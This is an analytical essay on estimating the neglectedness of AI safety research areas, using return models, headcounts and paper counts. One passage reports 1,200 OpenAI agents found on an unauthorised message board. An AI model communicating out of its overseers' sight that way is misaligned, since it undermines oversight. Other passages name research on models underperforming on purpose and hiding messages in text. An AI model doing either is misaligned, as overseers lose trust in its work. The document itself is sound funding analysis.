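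In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) supports the approximation with data from drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research, but accepts that it can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The formula favours multi-agent safety most, but is least reliable there because that field is near its beginning.

### When fewer resources do not mean a higher return

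The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement value neglectedness highly with very little justification. This criticism has some merit, because small areas can differ from large ones in ways other than size.

An area may be too small for people to build on each other's work. The tenth researcher in a subject has colleagues from the first day who can check results, share code and referee papers competently, which a lone researcher lacks. Early work can also achieve little when a task requires a fixed amount of effort. The Global Priorities Project describes a task with a predictable part that always takes 1,000 units of effort, so the first 999 units can't finish it. 80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns are probably more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. It also argues that early work is valuable even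 if it solves nothing, because it reveals whether a subject is worth pursuing. That is a good reason to make a first grant to a tiny area, provided the grant is large enough to produce an informative result.

Other areas are small because they are unpromising. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which in some way causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. In the formula, low tractability should cancel out the advantage of neglect. 80,000 Hours says neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for it, and suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors would solve the problem anyway. It also thinks academics are most likely to neglect new fields and subjects that fall between two disciplines. Multi-agent safety fits that description because it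 draws on both machine learning and economics. I would still put more weight on a direct estimate of tractability, because the number of experts working on a subject doesn't show why others avoided it.

Early results can also make later work cheaper. Suppose a multi-agent project costs $1 million, or $500,000 once somebody has built a shared testbed for $2 million. A funder with $3 million should skip the testbed, because it could then run three projects instead of two. With $10 million, the testbed raises the number of projects from 10 to 16. Returns therefore rise with scale, which contradicts the logarithmic curve. Defenders of the curve can answer that this makes an early grant to a small area more valuable, since the builder should get credit for all the savings to later funders. That is right only if later funders come, because otherwise the first funder has spent $2 million on a testbed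 that hardly anyone uses.

The formula also treats areas as separate, although work in one area often helps another. Interpretability methods, for example, can make evaluations more accurate. If every unit of good from interpretability brought another half unit through better evaluations, its return in the invented table would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, above the 0.72 for evaluations. 80,000 Hours says importance should ideally include such benefits. It also recommends that people working together spread out over several problems, which it calls the portfolio approach. Neither suggestion includes an estimate of how large the benefits are, and a modest guess is enough to change the ranking.

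Some work does not have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul rubbish out of a yard, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Running a standard evaluation on every new model is similar. The tenth model costs about as much to test as the first, so the amount of testing others have already funded is a poor guide to the value of the next test.

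### Dividing researchers between two methods

Diminishing returns within each line of research are a reason not to put every researcher on the most promising one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They could use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agreed that crystallography was more likely to work, so every chemist chose it, and they still have not found the structure.

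In Kitcher's model, *N* researchers divide between two methods. If *n* of them use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited researchers, and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. He assumes for simplicity that at most one method can succeed. The chance that somebody finds the answer is then highest when the number using the better method is

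*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

With 20 researchers, *k* = 0.1, and limits of 60% for the better method and 30% for the other, the formula puts 13.5 researchers on the better method. Rounding down to 13 is very slightly better than rounding up to 14. If everyone chooses the better method, the chance of success is 52%. A split of 13 and 7 raises it to 59%, because the twentieth person on the better method would add only 0.9 percentage points, while the first person on the other adds 2.9.

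With five researchers, however, all of them should use the better method. Splitting them between methods helps only when *kN* is greater than ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂. That difference is 0.69 in this example, and *kN* is 0.5 for five researchers.

Kitcher also considered the case where a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Its chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once the method has all the people it can use. The table applies both kinds of curve to the same 20 researchers.

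| Split between better and worse method | Returns diminish from the start | Critical mass, levelling off at 8 people | Critical mass, levelling off at 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| 13 and 7 | 59% | 89% | 52% |

Splitting a community of 20 people between two methods is clearly right if 8 people are enough to exhaust a method, because the community can then nearly exhaust both. If a method needs all 20, splitting leaves both short of people. A funder deciding whether to support a second line of research therefore needs some idea of how many people it takes to get one going, which can't be worked out from the number of people already in each line.

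Researchers won't necessarily divide themselves well between methods. Kitcher supposed that they want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. In the example with diminishing returns, two people would leave the crowded method, and then nobody else would gain by moving. This 18–2 split gives a 56% chance of success, which is higher than with no split but lower than with the best one.

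This is harder when a method needs a critical mass of people. Where methods level off at 8 people, each of the 20 on the better method has a 3% chance of the prize. One who left alone would have about 1.3%, while four who moved together would each have 3.75%. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors who can move a whole group might solve this. A funder that reserves money for a neglected area can do the same by paying several teams to start at once.

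According to the page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and a colleague found that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes Kitcher's model behave quite differently. Kitcher acknowledged that real scientists don't know the probabilities, but defended the assumption that they do as an idealisation. The criticism matters most for his hope that ambition will divide researchers well by itself. A funder can choose a split directly but still has to guess the curves.

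The model fits some choices in AI safety better than others. Probing an AI system's internals and testing its behaviour are two possible ways to detect deception, much like the chemists' two methods. Multi-agent safety mostly addresses different problems, so it would still be needed if interpretability succeeded.

### What happens as fields grow

Studies of other sciences give some evidence on crowding. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They argued that when researchers publish very many papers, readers have too little time to absorb new ideas and fall back on work they already know. Competition between many new ideas may also stop any one of them from spreading.

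In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. Across all subjects, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers was also more stable in larger fields, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000.

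Chu and Evans also used a disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a new paper without also citing the older work it builds on. They estimated that 49% of papers were disruptive in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in fields publishing 100,000. This is the most striking result but also the weakest, because the index is sensitive to the length of reference lists. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) shows that these lists have grown over time, which pushes the index towards zero whatever the papers contain. Large fields tend to be recent, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from this bias.

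In a separate study, Park and colleagues reported that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that Vincent Holst and co-authors found that most of the decline disappeared once they corrected problems in the data. Park's group disputes this. These criticisms don't affect the results on citation shares and rankings, which don't use the index.

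Field age is another possible explanation, since fields usually grow as they mature. Chu and Evans concede in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule it out directly. When they controlled for the year, a tenfold increase in papers still raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Individual scientists also cited famous papers more often when their field was larger, so new scientists with different habits can't fully explain the pattern.

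None of this measures marginal return. A field can make excellent progress while still citing the same papers, and Chu and Evans point out that molecular biology's most-cited paper dates from 1976. In *Science is getting harder*, Clancy finds a similar pattern in several other indicators. The numbers of scientists and papers have risen substantially, but discoveries that replace older ones have not increased to match. That fits diminishing returns, but it concerns sciences far larger than any area of AI safety.

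Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. A paper on multi-agent safety may therefore struggle for attention among all the other AI papers, even when its own topic is neglected, with few directly competing papers.

### The cost of moving scientists

Kitcher noted that the difficulty of retraining might keep scientists from spreading well across fields. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes issues calls offering $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours, partly to open up neglected fields. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to make up for a change of subject. He compared the money in each call with how closely the topic matched scientists' earlier work, and looked at who applied. Making up for a 30% change, which is common in the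 data, would take roughly $4 million, much more than any common NIH grant.

Even small changes in research topic were expensive. The appendix to Myers's full study, *The Elasticity of Science*, measures similarity by comparing the topics in each application with those in the scientist's earlier papers. Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a vaccine against an HIV-like virus, both in monkeys. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

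Similarity to past work affected applications far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning an award differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners went on to publish more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a single call may not build a lasting field.

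The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that scientists who pursue targeted calls appear to be more productive, which may more than offset these extra costs. AI safety researchers may also need less money to change topics than biologists, whose individual pieces of equipment often cost more than $100,000. A researcher who already studies language models can start testing groups of them without a new laboratory. Still, a call for multi-agent research will probably attract mostly people whose work was already close to the subject.

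Scientists who move to a new research area tend to have less success at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, studied 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited in the previous three years. Of the papers closest to the author's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it.

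Weaker scientists might move more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. The gap shrank but remained. A researcher's closest work was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be a hit than their other work, and their furthest was 1.8 points less likely. Hill and colleagues also studied scientists who had cited a paper several times before it was retracted, since the retraction gave these scientists a reason to change direction. Compared with similar scientists, their moves grew by 3.7 points and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

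COVID-19 is the closest parallel to a sudden need for research in a new area. Papers on the pandemic appeared in better journals than other papers did in 2020, but the penalty researchers faced for moving far from their earlier work mostly cancelled out this advantage. Larger teams, new co-authors and grants did not remove the penalty.

*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) argues that the study underexplores the benefits of moving to a new research area. The penalty may also have other explanations, such as rewards that arrive later. The reviewer questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields, but Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with fields and got similar results. The point about benefits is harder to answer. The first good paper in a neglected area might do a lot of good but get few citations because hardly anyone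 works there yet.

These costs reduce a funder's return in a small area that has to recruit from elsewhere. If newcomers to multi-agent safety were a third as productive as the people already there, the invented return of 2.4 would fall to 0.8, barely above the return for evaluations.

### What to count as resources

The formula works with any unit, but the choice can change the answer. The next table adds numbers of researchers for the same invented areas. Its results depend on the assumption that 1% more researchers, with the usual funding, solves the same share of the problem as 1% more money.

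| Area | Dollars so far | Full-time researchers | Good per extra $1 million | Good per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $100 million | 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Evaluations | $50 million | 60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Multi-agent safety | $10 million | 50 | 2.40 | 0.48 |

Multi-agent safety is the best place for an extra dollar, but evaluations is the best place for an extra researcher. The answers differ because evaluations has over four times as much funding per researcher as multi-agent safety. A foundation with more good applicants than money should compare the fields by dollars. A training programme with 20 graduates to place should compare them by researchers, assuming that other funders will pay for the graduates.

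80,000 Hours scores an area's neglectedness by its yearly spending, full-time staff or active supporters, whichever shows the most resources. Its scale treats $100,000 a year as equivalent to one full-time worker. Many AI researchers cost more than that, especially when computing is included, so an area will usually look more crowded when measured by money than by people.

Researchers differ in productivity, which a headcount ignores. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimated productivity from a nationally representative survey of researchers and found that it was very skewed. They calculated that allocating the same science budget more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars. In an area of 50 people, the arrival of one exceptional researcher could matter more than the next ten arrivals, but would raise the headcount by only 2%.

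Computing power is worth counting separately when it limits the work. A small simulation like *Colosseum* is cheap to run, but a test that needs millions of model runs is possible only if someone pays for them. Extra salaries would do little good where researchers are already waiting for computing power.

Paper counts are the worst measure of resources, because papers are mainly an output of those resources. With the same resources, a less productive area would look more neglected. AI tools make the problem worse. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports a study of 41 million research papers in which authors who used AI published more than three times as many articles as those who did not. Some of that gap may exist because productive authors adopt the tools sooner, but even so, the number of papers can rise without a rise in the number of researchers.

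A funder also has to choose between yearly figures and totals. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about the total an area has received so far, since past work has already solved the easier problems. 80,000 Hours' scale uses annual spending. An area that has received $10 million a year for a decade and one that started this year with $10 million get the same neglectedness score on that scale. But under logarithmic returns, the older area has a tenth of the marginal return if the two are equally important and tractable. Yearly headcounts also tend to make an old area look more neglected than it is.

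## How many researchers work in each area?

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so headcounts for the three areas are rough estimates. One of the two main estimates starts from a list of organisations and the other from a list of research topics. In both, multi-agent safety has far fewer researchers than the other two areas. Their figures for interpretability and evaluations differ by a factor of three or more, and neither estimate is enough to determine which of those two areas is larger.

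### A count of organisations

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed nearly 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research. He assigned each one to a single category and estimated its full-time equivalents (FTEs) from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He calls each estimate "an intuitive guess".

He counted about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, compared with about 300 in 2022. He counted another 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. An exponential curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 gives growth of 21% a year in technical FTEs and 24% a year in organisations.

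The rows of McAleese's technical table add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three organisations whose technical work he lists as ending in 2024. The total in the table's last line is still 645, which comes from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. Apart now appears once, with 30. The mistake doesn't affect the three areas here, because he files Apart under miscellaneous research.

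| Area | Organisations and their FTEs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's group 12, Timaeus 8, Tegmark Group 5, Tilde 5, Guide Labs 4, Simplex 2, Decode Research 2 | 122 |
| Evaluations | AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety | Vincent Conitzer's group 8, Softmax 3 | 11 |

Together the three areas have 233 FTEs, or 39% of the active total. The miscellaneous category has 190, more than any of the three.

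### One category for each organisation

McAleese counts 40 people at Anthropic and files them all under interpretability, where they make up a third of the total. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of them called interpretability. Others work on evaluations, on controlling untrustworthy models and on the character of Anthropic's chatbot. Moving all 40 people to other areas would cut interpretability to 82 FTEs, fewer than evaluations.

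Google DeepMind has an interpretability team and a team that runs evaluations, but all 30 of its FTEs are in the miscellaneous category, so none are counted under either area. OpenAI also has an interpretability team, but its 15 FTEs are counted under "LLM safety" (safety research on large language models).

The AI Security Institute's 50 FTEs make up half of the evaluations total. Arb Research says the institute also works on controlling models, on mathematical guarantees for safety methods, and on using models' internals to catch them underperforming on purpose. Some of those FTEs therefore belong in other areas, including interpretability.

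So few people work on multi-agent safety that reclassifying one or two organizations can greatly change the count. Arb Research lists ACS Research and the AI Objectives Institute among those working on theory for groups of AIs. McAleese counts ACS Research's 5 FTEs as interdisciplinary and puts the AI Objectives Institute's 16 in a separate non-technical table. Including all the staff of both organizations would nearly triple the multi-agent total, but that would be an overcount if they also do other work.

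The next table shows how much these choices matter. The split in its third row is invented.

| How the staff are filed | Interpretability | Evaluations | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in McAleese's table | 122 | 100 | 11 |
| Anthropic moved out of interpretability | 82 | 100 | 11 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a third of their staff in interpretability and a third in evaluations | 110 | 128 | 11 |
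| ACS Research and the AI Objectives Institute added to multi-agent safety | 122 | 100 | 32 |

A better method would split each organisation's staff between areas. That requires knowing what each team does, which is hard to learn from a website, especially at the large companies.

### The people who are not on the list

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a group on the list, objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, leaving out many academics who work on safety, some full time, without using that label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher also thought many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. McAleese's technical table has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

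The critic granted that some employees of safety organisations do other work, which inflates the count, but expected the omissions to have a larger effect. The counts for listed organisations may also be too low. McAleese gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, while the critic, who works there, estimated 18.

McAleese agreed with the main point. He gave the example of someone who identifies as a language model researcher and divides their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His count leaves such people out, and he said he might add an "other" category for them. He uses the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field, which is reasonable as long as readers know he is doing so.

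Counting company staff raises a similar problem. Another reader was surprised by how few people the table lists for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a third reader said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had tried to count teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and had estimated their size partly from their publications. He accepted that many other employees might work on safety some of the time and add significantly to the total.

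The count probably missed a larger proportion of researchers in evaluations and multi-agent work than in interpretability, so those two areas probably look smaller relative to interpretability than they are. An economist who studies collusion between pricing programs is doing research relevant to multi-agent safety, but probably works in an economics department. The evaluations total covers two non-profits and a government institute, but no university groups or company teams. Interpretability is better covered because several start-ups and academic groups specialise in it and are easy to find.

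### How fast the field has grown

The rise from 300 to 600 FTEs comes from comparing two different lists. The 2025 list includes organisations that McAleese had not counted in 2022, some of which already existed then. It also makes the simpler assumption that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind therefore counts as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

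Under that assumption, the organisations on the new list had 386 FTEs in 2022 and grew by about 16% a year to reach 604 in 2025. Growth from 300 to 604 would be 26% a year. The 16% figure is probably too low, because many of these organisations were smaller in 2022 than they are now. McAleese's model has about 50 people doing such research in 2015. One reader who was in the field then thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Overstating the early years makes growth look slower, so this also affects his 21% estimate.

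Another reader noticed that the new estimates for past years were consistently higher than the old ones. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, he may also be missing a third to a half of today's researchers. The true total would then be roughly 900 to 1,200. But part of the upward revision comes from the new assumption about past staffing, which doesn't affect the 2025 figure. The pattern supports the view that the count is too low, but doesn't reliably show by how much.

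The table gives 2023 as the founding year of all three evaluations organisations, and organisations founded since the start of 2023 have 65 of the 122 interpretability FTEs. Much of the dedicated capacity in both areas is therefore recent, although company teams and academics may have worked on the same problems earlier.

### Estimates for each research topic

The 2025 edition of Arb Research's annual survey of AI safety, funded by Coefficient Giving, estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most of the research agendas it covers. These agendas are clusters of work with similar methods, aims or leaders. The survey does not collate public funding figures. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, argued that nobody can improve an allocation of resources without knowing the current one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed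 to help funders see what had already been funded and how much, but said that "this proves to be hard".

The ranges are wide. Reverse engineering has 100–200 FTEs, steering a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity has 20–100, and testing whether models can hide messages in their text has 1–10. The total ranges for each area are as follows.

| Area | Agendas | Sum of low estimates | Sum of high estimates | McAleese's total |
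|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 384 | 934 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 361 | 690 or more | 100 |
| Multi-agent safety | 2 | 20 | 25 | 11 |

The high total for evaluations is open-ended because Arb Research gives two of the largest agendas, capability evaluations and attacks on current models, as "100+". For multi-agent safety, the table includes only the two agendas on theory and tools for aligning several AIs. Including the other four agendas in Arb Research's "multi-agent first" section would raise the range to 40–65, but most of them concern subjects such as how one AI should respect the values of different communities, which don't fit the definition used here.

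Even the low estimate for interpretability is three times McAleese's total, and the high one exceeds his count for all technical AI safety research. Part of the gap is real, because a count by topic can include researchers in ordinary university departments who don't belong to a safety organisation. Arb Research also defines interpretability broadly. For instance, it includes 30–60 FTEs who trace models' behaviour back to their training data, which doesn't have to involve looking inside the model.

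Double counting may explain much of the rest. *Methodology*, the page on how Arb Research made the review, says that people and work can appear under several agendas. It describes how the team collected and sorted papers but does not explain where the FTE ranges come from. Adding the ranges is legitimate if Arb Research divided each person's time between agendas, but if it counted everyone who works on a topic, the total may include the same researcher several times.

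Adding up the estimates for each agenda could count some researchers more than once, because the lists of names overlap. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, appears under five of the 14 interpretability agendas. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and have the same range of 30–60. In multi-agent safety, seven of the nine people named under tools also appear under theory. If those two agendas share most of their people, the area could have 10–15 researchers instead of 20–25, which would be close to McAleese's figure of 11.

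Adding up all the low estimates, or all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty in the total if the errors are independent, since some would cancel out. They may not be independent, because Arb Research used only public information and could have missed the same kinds of people in every agenda. The team asked 50 technical researchers to review the parts they knew best, which should have caught some large mistakes.

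The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, so its figures are now a year old. One of the team told a reader that they were thinking of updating the review in real time instead of once a year. That would help because they think the field is growing by about 20% annually.

Neither source's counts show whether interpretability or evaluations has more researchers. Arb Research's total ranges for the two areas overlap almost completely, and moving Anthropic out of interpretability reverses McAleese's order. Multi-agent safety has the fewest people in every version of the counts, but the gap varies widely. Interpretability has 2.6 times as many people (82 to 32) if Anthropic is moved out of it and the two extra organisations are added to multi-agent safety, and 47 times as many using Arb Research's high estimate for interpretability and low estimate for multi-agent safety. For a funder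 who treats a low headcount as a sign of neglect, the case for favouring multi-agent safety could therefore be anywhere from modest to overwhelming.

### When AI does some of the research

Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and labels the figures "Not counting the AIs". The label is partly a joke, but AI systems now do work that would once have required more people. In *Colosseum*, the 2026 study of collusion described earlier, a language model scored the agents' conversations. A headcount would include the study's authors but not that model.

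If AI agents take over tasks that used to fill 60% of a researcher's time, the researcher can do 2.5 times as much, because each project needs only 40% of the human time it did before. In an area where agents can take over only 20% of the work, a researcher can do 1.25 times as much. If each area had 50 researchers, the first would do as much work as 125 researchers without agents, and the second as much as 62.5.

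People also have to check the agents' work. If checking takes 20% of the original time in the first area, the gain falls from 2.5 times to about 1.7. Arb Research's review shows why checking is necessary. The team used language models to filter and sort more than 3,000 links, and says it watched the results closely. But a reader from AE Studio found that the review's entry on the company gave invented titles for all three papers it listed, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist.

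The gains will probably differ across the three areas. Arb Research describes tools that automatically write descriptions of patterns inside a model, which help with interpretability, and agents that search leading models for a specified behaviour, which help with evaluations. In multi-agent safety, agents can run simulations cheaply, but people still have to decide whether a simulated market resembles a real one.

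Counting the agents as staff wouldn't solve this. METR found 1,200 OpenAI agents on the unauthorised message board in 2026, twice the number of people in McAleese's technical count, but a company can start or stop that many agents at will. Spending on computing and model use is a better supplement to headcount because it limits how much work the agents can do. An area with few people and a large computing budget may be less neglected than it looks. Funders could ask applicants to report this spending along with their staff numbers.

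## What do counts of papers show?

Papers are easier to count than people because conferences and preprint sites list every one by title. A 2026 count of conference papers includes 657 on interpretability and 45 on multi-agent safety. Its total for evaluations ranges from 55 to 682, depending on which kinds of testing are included.

To count the papers in an area, someone has to decide which ones belong to it. A language model can classify papers by their titles and abstracts, a search engine can find papers that contain chosen words, or an algorithm can group papers that cite each other. Each method makes different mistakes, which matter most for small areas.

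### Sorting papers with a language model

The 2026 count, a public tracker, covers 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR (2019 to 2026), ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read every title and abstract and separate AI safety papers from those on neighbouring subjects such as fairness and reliability. The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 labels.

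| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise in safety papers. The conferences grew more than fourfold, but if safety had kept its 2019 share of papers, it would have had about 40 in 2026 instead of 999.

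Interpretability is the largest area, with 28% of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended) is second with 457 papers, followed by adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them) with 298 and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286. Dangerous-capability evaluations have 55 papers and multi-agent safety has 45, about 2% each. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

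The compilers also searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve (16%). Nine papers are too few to say much about 2019, but the share was also higher across all the safety papers from 2019 to 2025, at about a third. The compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of the affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

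Most of the recent growth has therefore come from researchers outside these organisations, which supports the objection that McAleese's headcount leaves out many people.

The compilers acknowledge that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that readers can check it. They don't rate each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk. They found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it too. A narrow paper with a vague connection to serious risks therefore counts as much as a central one.

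Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including several on language processing and on ethics. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the tracker. This supports the tracker's estimate of overall growth, but about 60% of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences as the tracker's, and two counts can reach similar totals while including different papers.

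Silva calls the definitions a design choice, since the language model has to be given a definition of safety. Silva classes interpreting "highly capable systems" as safety, and explaining narrow or already deployed models as reliability. A method for finding concepts inside a small image classifier in 2020 would count as reliability, but the same method applied to an advanced chatbot in 2025 would count as safety. Some of the apparent growth in safety research may therefore come from researchers who kept their methods and switched to larger models.

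The definitions also separate safety from ethics, and each paper can have only one main class. Silva is concerned that this way of defining safety leaves out racism. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

### Searching for words

Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free preprint site, whether or not a conference accepts them. A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety counts arXiv papers whose titles or abstracts contain chosen phrases. This method covers far more work than three conferences do, but the counts depend heavily on which phrases are chosen.

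The search for interpretability papers originally included the word "interpretability" on its own, which researchers use throughout machine learning. For example, the abstract of a paper on predicting hospital admissions might include the phrase "better interpretability" even though the researchers never looked inside a model. When the compiler dropped the word and kept more specific terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing", the count fell severalfold. The table shows the corrected series next to the results of a combined search for all safety papers.

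| Year | Interpretability | All AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

Interpretability papers increased 9.5-fold over these four years and safety papers 10.9-fold, so interpretability roughly kept pace with the field. Dividing one column by the other doesn't give interpretability's true share, because the two searches use different terms and some interpretability papers may not appear in the combined search. The 2025 count of 657 papers matches the tracker's total for all years by coincidence.

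The way researchers use a phrase can also change. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, began as safety research and became a standard way to train commercial chatbots. The search for it and related methods found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, but many of the later ones are probably ordinary engineering. By contrast, researchers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, for years before they settled on that name, so the search finds hardly any papers from before 2024.

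A count of multi-agent safety papers could miss relevant work and include irrelevant work. Researchers may write about collusion, cooperation or hidden messages without using the words "multi-agent safety". "Multi-agent" is also a common term in robotics, and the dataset's search for multi-agent work includes arXiv's robotics category, so it could pick up papers on coordinating delivery drones.

Adding up the counts from the separate topic searches would count some papers twice. For example, the compiler treats activation steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity) both as part of interpretability and as a topic of its own. The combined search counts each paper once, so it is the better guide to the size of the whole field, but it doesn't divide the total between areas.

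### Grouping papers by citation

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses a method that depends less on wording. Its Map of Science originally grouped the world's research papers into clusters based on which ones cited one another. Toner and Acharya (2022) used the map in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to look for work on interpretability, robustness and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of following a written goal.

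They still needed keywords to start. For interpretability, these were "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". They listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half the papers were about AI. After reading 20–30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers. Unlike a plain keyword search, this method also finds related papers that contain none of the keywords.

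Two of the eight clusters were on interpretability, with 3,521 and 1,483 papers. Toner and Acharya judged 86% of the first and 79% of the second relevant, or about 4,200 papers in total. The tracker has only 66 safety papers of any kind through 2021. CSET's map covers far more than the tracker's three conferences, but the difference in definitions must also explain some of the gap. The smaller cluster was about extracting decision rules from neural networks, and a classifier meant to find research on advanced AI might well put that under reliability.

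The relevance estimates are rough. Toner and Acharya give a margin of 10 percentage points either way, but they list one reward-learning cluster as 81% relevant in the main text and 56% in the appendix. They also left out a cluster of 548 papers on language processing because they thought only about 16% of it was relevant. Some of those papers studied how neural networks represent language, which is close to what many interpretability researchers now do. Toner and Acharya called this a particularly unclear case.

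They did not look for evaluations or multi-agent safety at all, so their study is no evidence that either area was neglected in 2022.

CSET had already rebuilt the map by the time it published the study, and the study's clusters no longer exist in the same form. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that runs the map, changed it again in December 2025. It now groups papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that the old method sometimes joined papers on very different subjects because one cited another. The new clusters don't correspond one-to-one with the old ones, so nobody can measure growth since 2022 by following Toner and Acharya's clusters forward.

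The map now has more than 91,000 clusters. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* ranks one of them, "Security and Safety of Language Models", among the 50 fastest-growing in all of science. Judging by its name, the cluster could combine evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards. The ranking shows where research is expanding, but it doesn't help a funder choose between those subjects.

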